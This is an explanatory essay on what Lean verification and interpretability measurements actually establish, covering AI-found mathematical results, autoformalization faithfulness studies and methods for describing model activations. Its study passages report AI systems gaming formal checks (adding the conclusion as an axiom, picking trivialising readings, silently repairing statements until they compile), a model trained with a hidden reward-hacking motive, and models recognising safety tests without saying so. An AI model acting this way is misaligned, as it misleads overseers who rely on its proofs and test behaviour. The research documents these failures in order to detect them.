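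A December release shows how easily people can extend "checked in Lean" from one theorem to related ones. The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere is the same as that sphere for the purposes of calculus. OpenAI posted six papers against it, dated December 4. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the Lean code proves that one counterexample exists, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The papers claim more than this, including that there are infinitely many counterexamples.

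The main result has two proofs, and only one of them has been checked in Lean. The other uses tools that the mathematician Kim Morrison helped to invent. Morrison (2026) writes in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* that, "very sadly", this second route has no Lean proof yet, "so maybe it is nonsense!" The remark is half a joke, but it is right to distinguish the two arguments. A reader told only that Lean has verified the result could not tell which proof was checked.

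### Statements that take thousands of lines

A Lean expert can usually compare a Lean statement with its English version quickly if Mathlib already defines the terms, but recent research often uses terms that Mathlib doesn't define. Buzzard points to a proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, which needs more than 10,000 lines of new code just to state the conjecture.

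The classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, is a harder case. The list includes 26 exceptional groups called sporadic groups. The AI company Axiom announced a formally verified proof in 2026. The file containing the statement imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library, and around 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine the statement's meaning. When Buzzard wrote, he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

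In his view, by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable up to a point. The theorem says that every finite simple group is on the list. If a typo had replaced one sporadic group with something else, the real group would be missing, the theorem would be false, and the proof would have failed. But an error that added extra groups would have made the theorem easier to prove, so the proof would still have gone through. The statement of an unproved conjecture, such as Hodge's, can't be tested even in this partial way.

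Friedman believes Lean-verified claims but says this is basically an appeal to authority. For a statement this long, the authority includes whatever wrote the 5,600 lines.

### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

In August 2026 a mathematician argued publicly that a Lean-checked result was about the wrong object. The result was one of ten in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, announced on August 1. An unreleased model found the arguments, people wrote them up with its help, and the model then translated each one into Lean.

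The conjecture, by the mathematician Alain Connes, concerns groups, which are collections of elements with a rule for combining them. Each group determines an algebra of operators, called its group von Neumann algebra, and different groups sometimes determine the same algebra. Connes conjectured that this never happens to a group that is ICC and has Kazhdan's property (T). The *conjugacy class* of an element g is the set of elements hgh⁻¹ for all h in the group. Weisstein, in *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, defines a group as ICC if it is infinite and every conjugacy class except that of the identity is infinite. Property (T) is a technical form of rigidity. To refute the conjecture, OpenAI needed two different groups with both properties and the same algebra.

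A day later J. L. Nielsen of the University of Kansas replied that one of OpenAI's groups had neither property. *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！* (梦晨, 2026), a report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, describes the objection. Nielsen traced the argument through 37,000 lines of Lean and concluded that the lemmas about ICC applied to a transformed version of the group rather than the original. In Nielsen's reading, the original contains central elements. A central element g commutes with every element h of the group, so hgh⁻¹ = g and the conjugacy class of g has only one member.

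Nielsen suggested three possible reasons Lean accepted the proof: the code's definition of property (T) might not match Kazhdan's, a proof about part of the group might have been mistaken for a proof about all of it, or the group in the code might not be the group in the English text. Nielsen had not independently checked whether the other group was ICC.

No kernel can rule out any of these, so the objection deserved an answer. But the same doubt applied to the rebuttal. According to its abstract, which theHigherGeometer was still sharing in mid-September, the rebuttal included its own Lean code, which compiled without errors or `sorry`, and it concluded that "The conjecture remains open." If the kernel is sound, it cannot have accepted proofs both that a group is ICC and that the same group is not. At least one side's code therefore failed to show what its English text concluded, and running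 more kernels could not show which.

Other proofs show that the conjecture is false, whatever one thinks of OpenAI's code. Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity*, gives a different counterexample, found mainly by AI systems under Zhou's guidance. A preliminary manuscript existed by July 27, before OpenAI's announcement. *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, which Anthropic hosts, gives another counterexample. One of its groups combines vectors of four whole numbers with certain four-by-four matrices. For this group, a reader can follow the point that Nielsen contested. Conjugating a nonzero vector v by a matrix h turns it into hv, and the matrices send v to infinitely many vectors, so v's conjugacy class is infinite.

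Zhou also describes OpenAI's groups as having both properties and explains why the groups differ. If you add two-bit numbers without carrying, every number plus itself is zero, but with carrying you have to add 1 four times to get back to zero. OpenAI's two groups contain parts that differ in roughly this way, and the difference does not show up in the algebra. Weisstein's entry in the online encyclopedia MathWorld also credits OpenAI with the disproof. Neither Zhou nor Weisstein audited the 37,000 lines, but Nielsen's objection most likely concerned a different group from the one in OpenAI's code.

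### How often code compiles but misstates the theorem

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. A translation passed if it compiled and two language models each rated its faithfulness at least 9 out of 10. On a separate sample of 59 translations, this test agreed with the majority of three human reviewers 91.5% of the time.

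The best of the eight was an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could search for information and test its code in Lean. Its code compiled for 87.2% of the statements but passed for only 57.7%. Human reviewers read all 67 translations that compiled but failed, and confirmed 54 as real mismatches. So for nearly a quarter of the statements, the agent wrote valid Lean with a different meaning.

For the other seven systems, the gap between the compile rate and the pass rate ranged from 1.3 to 21.2 percentage points. A system that rarely produces code that compiles will have a small gap too, so a small gap is not necessarily a good sign. The models specialised for theorem proving passed on only about 5% of statements.

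Zhang and colleagues switched the agent's tools on and off and found that the error messages from trying code out in Lean accounted for most of the improvement in compiling. But nearly half of that improvement consisted of translations that failed the faithfulness test. This is what one would expect if an agent repairs a statement until it compiles, whether or not the repair preserves the meaning.

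Newer models do far better. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each passed on 83% of the statements at the first attempt, compared with 21% for GPT-5.2. A closer review of their 54 rejected translations found only 4 real errors, under 1% of everything the two models wrote. That figure is probably too low, because Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the two reviewers and the review did not cover unfaithful translations that the judge had accepted. In the human audits of older systems, about 4% of accepted translations were wrong. Textbook statements are also easier to translate than research papers that need thousands of lines of new definitions.

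Even the statements used to test AI provers contain mistakes. 梦晨 mentions an audit of five common Lean benchmarks that produced 4,833 findings, including false statements and theorems that are only vacuously true.

These are mostly errors of translation, but a model that cannot prove the real statement might also rig one, on purpose or at least in effect. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, looked for this in GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, two models that are now old. For each of 303 logic problems written in English, the model had to turn the premises into axioms, state the conclusion in Lean and prove either the conclusion or its negation.

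In some runs, Kim and colleagues told the model which of the two to prove, and they ran every problem both ways. Unless the premises contradict each other, a faithful translation allows at most one of these proofs, so a model that produced both must have translated the problem unfaithfully at least once. Models produced both proofs for 3% to 11% of problems, and faults in the problems explained many of those cases. The models more often reported failure, as they did in 40% to 76% of the runs with an assigned answer, even when the prompt hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. Kim and colleagues conclude that the models did not systematically game the task, but warn that their tests could miss subtler cases.

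The results changed when they split the work into two stages, first fixing the translation and then asking for the proof. GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs, and in more than half of the cases they classified, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. Comparing the code from the two stages reveals these additions. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the fixed translation. Its errors came earlier, when it translated the premises, so comparing the stages doesn't reveal them. Printing the axioms would not help much either, because every premise is an axiom in this setup and a mistranslated one looks as legitimate as the others.

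In one problem, a premise was about the place where someone had won, while the conclusion was about the event. DeepSeek-R1 noted in its reasoning that reading the premise as a claim about the event would make the theorem trivial. It chose that reading, and Lean accepted the proof. GPT-5 treated the place and the event as distinct, could not derive the conclusion, and added it as an axiom. Lean accepted that proof too, but GPT-5 then answered "uncertain" because it considered the axiom illegitimate.

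## Does an explanation of a checked proof inherit its correctness?

Even when the Lean statement matches the English theorem, the kernel has not checked the English proof, which mathematicians read to learn why the theorem is true.

Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, a rule called *proof irrelevance*, so its verdict doesn't depend on which argument succeeded. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (Mao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) calls a formal proof faithful if it follows the written proof step by step, in the same order and from the same assumptions. This is *proof-level* faithfulness, whereas the comparison of theorems in the previous section concerned only *statement-level* faithfulness.

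### A wrong proof with a correct translation

Bastounis and colleagues show the difference with the school-level theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. In their deliberately wrong English proof, they factor the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claim that both factors are nonnegative. The factorisation fails at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1 and the product equals −1. The claim about the factors is also false, because x − 1 is negative when x < 1.

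They gave this proof to GPT-6 Astra and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The model returned code that compiled, but the code used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), instead of the one in the proof. The correct factorisation proves the theorem because a square is never negative and x + 1 is nonnegative when x ≥ −1. A user who saw only that the code compiled could easily conclude that the original argument was right.

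The model also replaced a correct argument. The theorem was that, for a symmetric matrix A, the trace of A² (the sum of its diagonal entries) is never negative. The English proof first changes coordinates to make A diagonal, while the Lean proof directly adds up the squares of A's entries. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (b, c), for example, the trace of A² is a² + 2b² + c².

Bastounis and colleagues attribute both substitutions to how such systems work. The AI uses the English proof as a guide and revises its code until Lean accepts a proof of the theorem. Lean does not compare the code with the English proof, and if the English proof is wrong, the AI can succeed only by departing from it.

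### The Navier–Stokes paper and its code

Press reports on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result differed on what Lean had checked. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* described the code as "a formalisation of the argument". Scientific American reported OpenAI's statement that Lean had certified the proof, and added that this "all but guarantees its correctness". Quanta Magazine wrote, most accurately of the three, that Lean had checked the *result*. OpenAI's description of the code also refers to "the results presented in" the paper.

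Bastounis and colleagues compared the two arguments and describe two differences. The first involves an operator N that takes the derivative of a function in one fixed direction. For a function F of two variables that is periodic in both and averages to zero, N⁻¹F is the function, also with average zero, whose derivative in that direction is F. Both arguments bound N⁻¹F and its derivatives up to order m in terms of the derivatives of F. The English bound uses derivatives of F up to order m + 4, while the Lean bound uses derivatives up to order m + 5. The Lean bound is therefore weaker, and the kernel has not checked the English one.

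The extra derivative comes from an infinite sum. Both proofs split F into waves, each labelled by a pair of whole numbers k, where a larger k means faster oscillation.

1. Bounding m + 4 derivatives of F makes the size of wave k shrink like (1 + |k|)^−(m+4).
2. Taking m derivatives of the output loses m of these powers, and inverting N loses one more, which leaves (1 + |k|)^−3.
3. The number of pairs at distance about r from the origin grows in proportion to r, so the total behaves like the sum of r × r⁻³ = 1/r², which is finite.

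The Lean proof relies on an auxiliary result that uses the power −4 instead of −3, so it needs one more derivative.

The English bound looks correct by this calculation, and the theorem doesn't depend on it, since the Lean proof uses the weaker bound. The discrepancy is probably harmless, but the evidence for the English lemma is an ordinary calculation that a person has to check.

The second difference is in an argument that two solutions of the equations must be identical. Let w be the difference between their velocities. Both versions bound a term involving the pressure, using a region of radius R. The English bound depends on R and on B, a measure of how large w is in the region. The Lean bound also depends on A, which measures how sharply w varies there. The paper bounds B in terms of A, but this cannot remove A from the Lean bound, so the English bound doesn't follow from the Lean one.

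The proofs differ too. The English proof cites a published theorem about Riesz transforms, operators that help recover the pressure from the velocity. The Lean proof instead uses an inequality that brings in an extra derivative, which is where A comes from. If OpenAI's paper had misapplied the cited theorem, the Lean proof would not reveal the error.

Bastounis and colleagues argue that the English proof needs the same peer review as any other proof, but they don't claim it is wrong. Their position is reasonable, though two harmless-looking differences are little evidence of a mistake. They also expect substantial mistranslations in OpenAI's companion paper on the Euler equations, but they have examined it only briefly.

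### Is faithful translation harder than the halting problem?

The halting problem is to decide whether a given program will ever stop, and no program can do this correctly in every case. Bastounis and colleagues argue that faithfully translating mathematics into Lean is even harder, because a translator must resolve ambiguities in the text.

In their example, a textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers, where p is a given polynomial. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but r exists only if n does. If p is x₁ + x₂ − n, for instance, then x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is a solution for every n, so no n fits the definition.

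Lean can accept a translation even then, because its function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 for the empty set, which makes r equal to 1. Bastounis and colleagues count this as a mistranslation, so in their view a faithful translator must recognise such cases and refuse to translate them.

The problem is so hard because it is hard to recognise them. With nine or more unknowns, a polynomial can encode any program, so that the equation has a solution exactly when the program halts on input n. The n in the textbook then exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input. Even a machine that could solve the halting problem would have to try the inputs one by one, and if the program halted on all of them, the search would never end. The paper proves that no other method works either.

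The difficulty of faithful translation has no upper bound. The paper measures it by the number of nested limits a computer needs to reach the answer. The halting problem needs one. A computer can run the program for longer and longer, guessing "never halts" until the program halts, and its guesses eventually settle on the right answer, although nobody can tell in general when they have. The textbook problem needs two limits, and adding more layers of "for every" and "there is" to the definition of n raises the number without end. Bastounis and colleagues call faithful translation "harder than any computational problem" in this sense.

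The theorem has less bearing on translation than this phrase suggests, because the textbook passage has a clear meaning and the open question is whether n exists. A translator doesn't have to answer that, just as it can translate Goldbach's conjecture without knowing whether the conjecture is true. It could state "n exists" as a separate claim, put `sorry` in place of the proof and make the algebra depend on that claim. A reader would then see exactly what the textbook assumed. The problem becomes impossible only if the translator must also certify that everything the text defines exists, which is normally the author's job.

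The theorem also assumes a translator that always either translates the text or declares it untranslatable. It does not apply to a translator that may answer "I don't know", and Bastounis and colleagues accept that a trustworthy translator would often have to give that answer.

The theorem rules out a single method that works for every text, but a particular text can still be easy to check. The case of x₁ + x₂ − n took one line to settle, and programmers often prove that particular programs halt. Neither Navier–Stokes discrepancy involves an object that might not exist. GPT-6 Astra described each discrepancy in just over three minutes. However, the prompts pointed it to the right passage, and the researchers still had to check its answers by hand.

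A project by Meta is better evidence that translation is hard in practice. Meta announced in spring 2026 that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with other AIs doing most of the checking for faithfulness. Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user, Jack McCarthy, who examined one of the books. Meta reported that it had formalised 56% of that book's target statements, but McCarthy could not find a formalised statement without a fatal error.

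### Making the formal proof follow the written one

If the problem comes from accepting any proof that compiles, one remedy is a stricter test. Mao and colleagues' system, Pistis, fixes the outline of the formal proof before searching for the details. A language model divides the written proof into small segments and turns the claim in each one into an intermediate goal in Lean, with `sorry` as a placeholder for its proof. AI agents then prove the goals in order. They may add steps between goals but may not change the outline.

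Proposition 6 of Book I of Euclid's *Elements* states that a triangle with two equal angles has two equal sides. Euclid supposes that the sides are unequal, cuts the longer one to match the shorter, and derives a contradiction. A short Lean proof can instead match the triangle with its own mirror image, which is valid but uses none of Euclid's steps. Pistis prevents this substitution by requiring his cut and his contradiction to appear where he put them.

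An outline has to meet five conditions:

| Condition | Requirement | Checked by |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The segments together make up the whole written proof | Script |
| Atomicity | Each segment makes one claim, with its assumptions marked | Human expert |
| Atomic faithfulness | The Lean version of each claim and assumption means the same as the English | Human expert |
| Order | The claims appear in the same order in both proofs | Script |
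| Citation | Each result that a segment cites appears before that segment's claim | Script |

Lean then checks that the completed proof is valid.

Under these rules, the wrong proof about x³ − x² − x + 1 could not pass. The factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)² would be a separate goal, and no agent could prove it, because the two sides differ at x = 0. When attempts to prove a goal fail, Pistis also tries to refute it. In a test on an AI-written proof about isosceles triangles, it disproved one sentence, which said that a certain angle was a right angle.

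Mao and colleagues applied Pistis to 92 propositions from the first three books of the *Elements* and marked 52 gaps. Two of these were wrong citations in the English edition. In one, a step that cuts a line in half cites the proposition for halving an angle. Reviewers also rated how closely the steps followed Euclid in a sample from Book I, without knowing which system had produced each proof. Pistis averaged 4.52, compared with 3.68 for an earlier formalisation that its makers had also presented as faithful.

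A formal proof can't match a written one perfectly, because it must fill in steps that the author skipped. The five conditions are therefore necessary but not sufficient. Two of them also require a person to compare English with Lean, so the problem of matching statements recurs for every sentence. Single sentences are much easier to compare than whole proofs, but OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper is more than 120 pages long, and Pistis has so far handled only Euclidean geometry.

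### Silent repairs in student proofs

In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) tested a similar design on unfinished and often mistaken proofs that students in a linear algebra course wrote in ordinary language. One part of the system turned each step into a Lean statement, and another tried to prove it. A third translated the Lean statement back into English without seeing the student's text, so that the student could check whether it matched what they meant.

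The students submitted 137 proofs in 23 sessions. Experts judged that the system had translated 18 of the 1,038 correct steps unfaithfully (2%), compared with 22 of the 117 incorrect steps (19%). Unfaithful translation was about eleven times as common in incorrect steps, where a faithful check matters most.

In twelve cases the student had made a small mistake, such as leaving out a transpose, that made the dimensions of two matrices incompatible. Lean rejects a statement containing such a product before anyone tries to prove it. The system kept revising the statement until it compiled, which corrected the mistake even though its instructions said to preserve the student's meaning. Separating the statement from the proof therefore doesn't remove every incentive to repair the student's work. The system could report the failure instead, but it would then have to distinguish the student's mistakes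 from its own.

The students, none of whom could write a Lean proof, recognised most of these changes. They agreed with the experts on 83% of the unfaithful steps and 87% of the faithful ones.

The system also has to explain its rejections, but only 61 of 97 error messages about individual steps (63%) correctly described the problem. Lean's errors often concern details much finer than the step a student wrote, so even an accurate account of the error can be useless to the student. The system also rejected 40 (4%) of the 1,020 correct steps that it had translated faithfully, mostly because it failed to find a proof.

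### Writing the English from the formal proof

A model could instead ignore the original paper and write a new explanation from the Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues point out that this is also a translation and needs its own check. But the source is better, since every step of a formal proof has an exact meaning.

Hattori, Matsuzaki and Fujiwara (2025), in *Natural Language Translation of Formal Proofs through Informalization of Proof Steps*, give the model a template for each kind of step, along with plain-language descriptions of the theorems involved. For a step that rewrites the goal, the model fills in the template "By using [theorems], [goalsBefore] becomes [goalsAfter]". It then summarises the resulting sentences in stages that follow the structure of the formal proof, first condensing the argument for each intermediate claim into a short passage and then combining the passages.

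One of the researchers graded 1,242 translated steps written by GPT-4.1-mini, now an old model. With templates and descriptions, 89% were correct, compared with 53% without either. Most of the improvement came from fewer omissions and less clutter. But the share of steps containing false information rose from 3.5% to 5.2%, because the fuller sentences gave the model more chances to make mistakes.

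Small error rates add up over a whole proof. The proofs in the test averaged about 33 steps, so if the 5.2% of steps that were false were spread at random, fewer than one proof in five would have none. Summarising in stages seems to help with the larger structure. None of the 17 staged summaries departed seriously from the formal proof, while 4 of the 17 written in one go added reasoning that wasn't in it or contained major logical faults.

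Accuracy is only part of a good explanation. In *ProofTeller*, Jobanputra, Kovtunova and colleagues (2025) collected 150 machine-generated proofs about cell biology, recipes and drone flights to test whether models can also pick out what matters. Each model had to choose up to three key steps in each proof, summarise the proof, and write a short message for a particular reader, such as a drone pilot.

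The nine models tended to choose steps close to the conclusion, while the human annotators chose steps from throughout the proof. In one drone proof, the last few steps only convert a damage warning into a general warning and then into "warning level 5". A small model gave the circular explanation that the system had flagged the drone for damage because of "warningofdronedamage(d)". A human instead told the pilot that a propeller had detached and the drone was unbalanced.

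In a 2026 follow-up, Jobanputra and colleagues report average ratings from five people for four of the models and for the human texts. Coverage measures how much of the important content a text includes.

| Writer | Summary: faithfulness | Summary: coverage | Message: faithfulness | Message: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.80 | 4.80 | 4.96 | 4.47 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4.00 | 4.60 | 4.24 | 4.33 |
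| Mistral-3.2-24B | 3.86 | 4.63 | 4.11 | 4.19 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.00 | 3.84 | 4.44 | 3.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.76 | 3.65 | 3.67 | 3.69 |

All four models scored below the human writers on every measure, even though they were given a correct proof. Llama-3.3-70B wrote the most faithful messages of the four but covered the least, so a high faithfulness score can partly reflect saying less. These models are all old, and current ones may do considerably better.

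The follow-up also tested whether the models need the whole proof. In some runs they received only a *justification*, a minimal set of starting facts and rules from which the conclusion follows. For drones, seven expert judges preferred the message based on the full proof in 82.5% of comparisons, because it named the danger (a possible crash into a rock) while the other listed coordinates and speed. For biology, they more often preferred the message based on the justification. One such message said that certain cells model glioblastoma, a type of cancer. The message based on the full proof called them only "cancer models", possibly because the later steps of the proof had already replaced glioblastoma with the general category.

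## Can a description of a model's internals be trusted when the measurement behind it is exact?

A network's activations don't come with defined meanings, as the steps of a formal proof do, so a person or, more often, another language model has to describe what they represent.

Suppose a model reads "She moved to Lyon" and researchers record the following (the figures are invented):

- *An activation.* At the token "Lyon", layer 20 of the network computes a particular list of 4,096 numbers.
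- *The strength of a feature.* A feature is a pattern that researchers have picked out in the activations. One feature fires on "Lyon" with strength 8.2.
- *The effect of an intervention.* When researchers delete this feature and run the model again, the probability that it answers "France" to "Which country does she live in?" falls from 90% to 40%.

All three facts are exact, but "this feature represents French cities" is an interpretation. The measurements fit "places in France" just as well, and distinguishing the two labels would require further tests, such as checking whether the feature activates on "Normandy".

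### Labels for neurons and features

Large networks have far too many neurons for people to label by hand. In 2023 Bills and colleagues had a language model write the labels and then tested them by simulation. Most later systems follow their method, which Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, summarise. With the scoring step included, it works like this:

1. Run a large body of text through the network and collect the passages where a neuron fires most strongly.
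2. Show these passages, with the neuron's strength on each token, to a larger language model, which writes a short label.
3. Give the label and a set of passages to a *simulator*, a language model that predicts the neuron's strength on each token without seeing the true values.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and true strengths. A perfect label would allow a correlation of 1, and a useless one gives about 0.

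If the label is "names of months" but the neuron also fires on "Tuesday", the simulator predicts nothing there and the score drops.

Early scores were low. On 400 neurons from OpenAI's release of this work, GPT-4's simulations had an average correlation with the true values of 0.16. One reason is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers have largely moved to *sparse autoencoders*. These express each activation as a combination of a few features from a long learned list, and the features are usually easier to describe than neurons.

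Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) raised a different objection, that a label can score well and still fail to describe what the neuron does. The simulation test checks only when a neuron fires. A neuron could fire on every French city while the model's answers about France depend on other parts of the network. Only an intervention can show whether the neuron affects the output.

### Scoring a label without reading it

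Many current systems use a simpler test called *fuzzing*. A language model reads the label and a short passage with some tokens marked, and decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. In the genuine examples, the marked tokens are the ones where the feature fired strongly. In the others, the feature did not fire, and a program chose which tokens to mark.

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) tried to pass this test without the label. The data were 1,001 stored test runs from the public website Neuronpedia, covering 500 features of the small model GPT-2. A rule that only counts the marks was right 96.9% of the time, averaged over the two types of passage. The language models that had read the labels were right 83.8% of the time.

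Counting the marks works because the program places more of them, on average, in false examples than in genuine ones. In a genuine example, it marks the tokens where the feature reaches at least 30% of its peak, an average of 1.9 tokens. In a false example, it marks as many tokens as the feature typically fires on at any strength, an average of 3.6. In one stored run, every false example had two marks and every genuine one had one, so counting the marks identified all 25 correctly.

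The counting rule requires knowing how many marks the false examples have. A version without this information still scored 90.2% on another 500 features, compared with 84.4% for the language models.

Simulation scores have a similar weakness. Neuronpedia cuts its passages around the point where the feature fires most strongly, so the peak falls on the middle token 91.3% of the time. Predicting that the feature fires only on the middle token gives an average correlation of 0.73 without using the label.

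The labels still contain real information, though they are far from a full description. On passages cut at random positions, a commercial model's predictions correlated at 0.33 with the true values when it read the real labels, and at 0.01 when it read labels shuffled between features. The language models may not have relied on the marks. When Chen gave both types of passage the same pattern of marks, counting the marks no longer beat chance, but the score of a Llama model barely changed. Chen also did not find that the cues changed which features ranked highest, although that test covered only 49 features.

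A high score on these data is still poor evidence for a label, because a rule that doesn't use the label can score higher. Chen recommends publishing each score next to the best score from such a rule.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues label some features without a language model. They find candidate words from the network's weights, run the network on each word, and keep only those that make the feature fire. This works only for features tied to particular words. For features that depend on context, language models sometimes write labels as vague as "variety of words on variety of topics".

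### Asking questions about an activation

A label describes one feature across many texts. A *verbalizer* is a language model trained to describe the activations from a single text. An *activation oracle* is a verbalizer that answers questions, such as "What is the secret word in this text?"

Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, explain how the activation gets into the oracle. The model under study, called the target, processes a prompt, and researchers record its activations at the last ten tokens. The oracle's own prompt contains ten placeholder tokens followed by the question. At each placeholder, the software adds the target's activation *h* to the oracle's activation *r*, after rescaling *h* to the same length:

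r′ = r + ‖r‖ · h/‖h‖

The oracle therefore receives the direction of *h* but not its length. It learns from about a million examples with known answers, including questions about hidden system prompts and the words near the activation.

An oracle can guess an answer from the question without using the activation. For example, it might answer "yes" when an auditor asks whether the target believes the user is Russian. In one test, researchers asked an oracle about a reply on electronic locks, and it invented a story about making a brand name memorable. Small changes in wording also raised or lowered the oracles' test scores by about 10%.

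### Natural language autoencoders

These last two findings come from Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, which Anthropic published in May. Their own method needs no question. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, consists of two language models that both start as copies of the target. The verbalizer turns an activation into a description, and the *reconstructor* tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Each round of training works as follows:

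1. The verbalizer receives an activation *h* and writes a description *z*.
2. The reconstructor reads *z* and outputs its estimate of the activation, AR(*z*).
3. A program computes the reconstruction loss, ‖h − AR(z)‖², which is the squared distance between the activation and the estimate.
4. The training software adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the loss, and uses reinforcement learning to make the verbalizer favour descriptions that led to a small loss.

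The standard measure of success is the *fraction of variance explained*, which compares the NLA's average loss with the loss from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives a loss of 0.5 and the NLA's loss is 0.15, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Training can't start from plain copies of the target model, because a language model has never received one of its own mid-network activations as input and writes nonsense about it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a *warm start*, in which they cut a text off at a random point and ask Claude Opus 4.5 which features of it a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer then learns to produce Claude's answer from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the answer. After the warm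 start alone, the reconstructions explain 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance in the activations.

The warm start teaches the verbalizer to write in English, but also teaches it one model's guesses about what another model is "thinking". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. The later training doesn't test whether the guesses are true, because the loss rewards any text from which the reconstructor can recover the activation.

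### What the descriptions have helped to find

NLAs have still helped researchers find real problems. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case, a distressed user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian even at tokens before "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when researchers changed the word to "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply well before the model used it and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

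This suggested that the model had learned to guess a user's "real" native language. The researchers searched the training data for a cause and found prompts translated into English whose replies were still in the original language. This discovery does not depend on the descriptions being accurate, because anyone with access to the data can inspect the faulty examples.

An intervention can also test a description. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 usually ends the next line with "rabbit", and the NLA's description at the line break already mentions a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse" instead. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. When this change was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and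 "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings, but the method succeeded only about half the time.

The effect of an intervention can depend heavily on the set-up. In another experiment, the system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the model's internals made the model give odd numbers more often. But the underlying behaviour changed with small details of the prompt and could not be reproduced through Anthropic's public interface.

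In a tougher test, an AI auditor examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Researchers had trained the model to exploit supposed biases of reward models, the systems that grade answers during training. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because it had learned that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate. The auditor succeeded if it identified this motive as the common cause of the model's odd habits. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors with an NLA and no access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for those with other tools.

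This is a clear improvement, but the auditors still failed in at least 85% of attempts. The result also depends on which layer the NLA is applied to. For a later layer, its output included individual habits but never the reward models. When auditors could search the model's pretraining documents, which described the biases openly, the NLA did not help them further.

### Does the model recognise a test?

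Safety tests are less informative if a model recognises them and behaves better than usual. Developers mostly look for signs of this recognition in the model's written reasoning, which can be misleading. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute on two Claude models. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without being asked in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

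NLAs might reveal what the written reasoning leaves out. In a simulated blackmail scenario, Opus 4.6 never voiced any suspicion in one transcript, but a description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Nobody can observe what the model really believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether their measurements moved in the right direction when they changed the conditions:

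- *Tests and real use.* The descriptions showed awareness of a test on 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark and in 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of ordinary conversations on claude.ai.
- *Steering.* The researchers added or subtracted a pattern that distinguishes "you are being tested" from a neutral prompt. Measured awareness rose or fell accordingly.
- *Realistic prompts.* When Claude rewrote test questions to look like ordinary requests, measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all eleven tests, although some of the differences were within the noise.

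These results are good evidence that the descriptions respond to something related to testing, but weaker evidence about the model's beliefs. A verbalizer could describe a question as benchmark-like even if the model had not concluded that it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' grader was meant to distinguish the two, but it counted "Hausa/Yoruba MMLU-style question conventions" as awareness, and that phrase could simply describe the question's format (MMLU is a well-known exam for AI models).

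The percentages also depend on the method. Researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if even one token's description mentioned a test. If one description in a thousand mentioned a test by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, about 5% of transcripts would count as showing awareness even if the model had none (1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). In the blackmail test, the method found less awareness than the model had openly expressed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure to compare tests or conditions, and warn against reading it as a probability.

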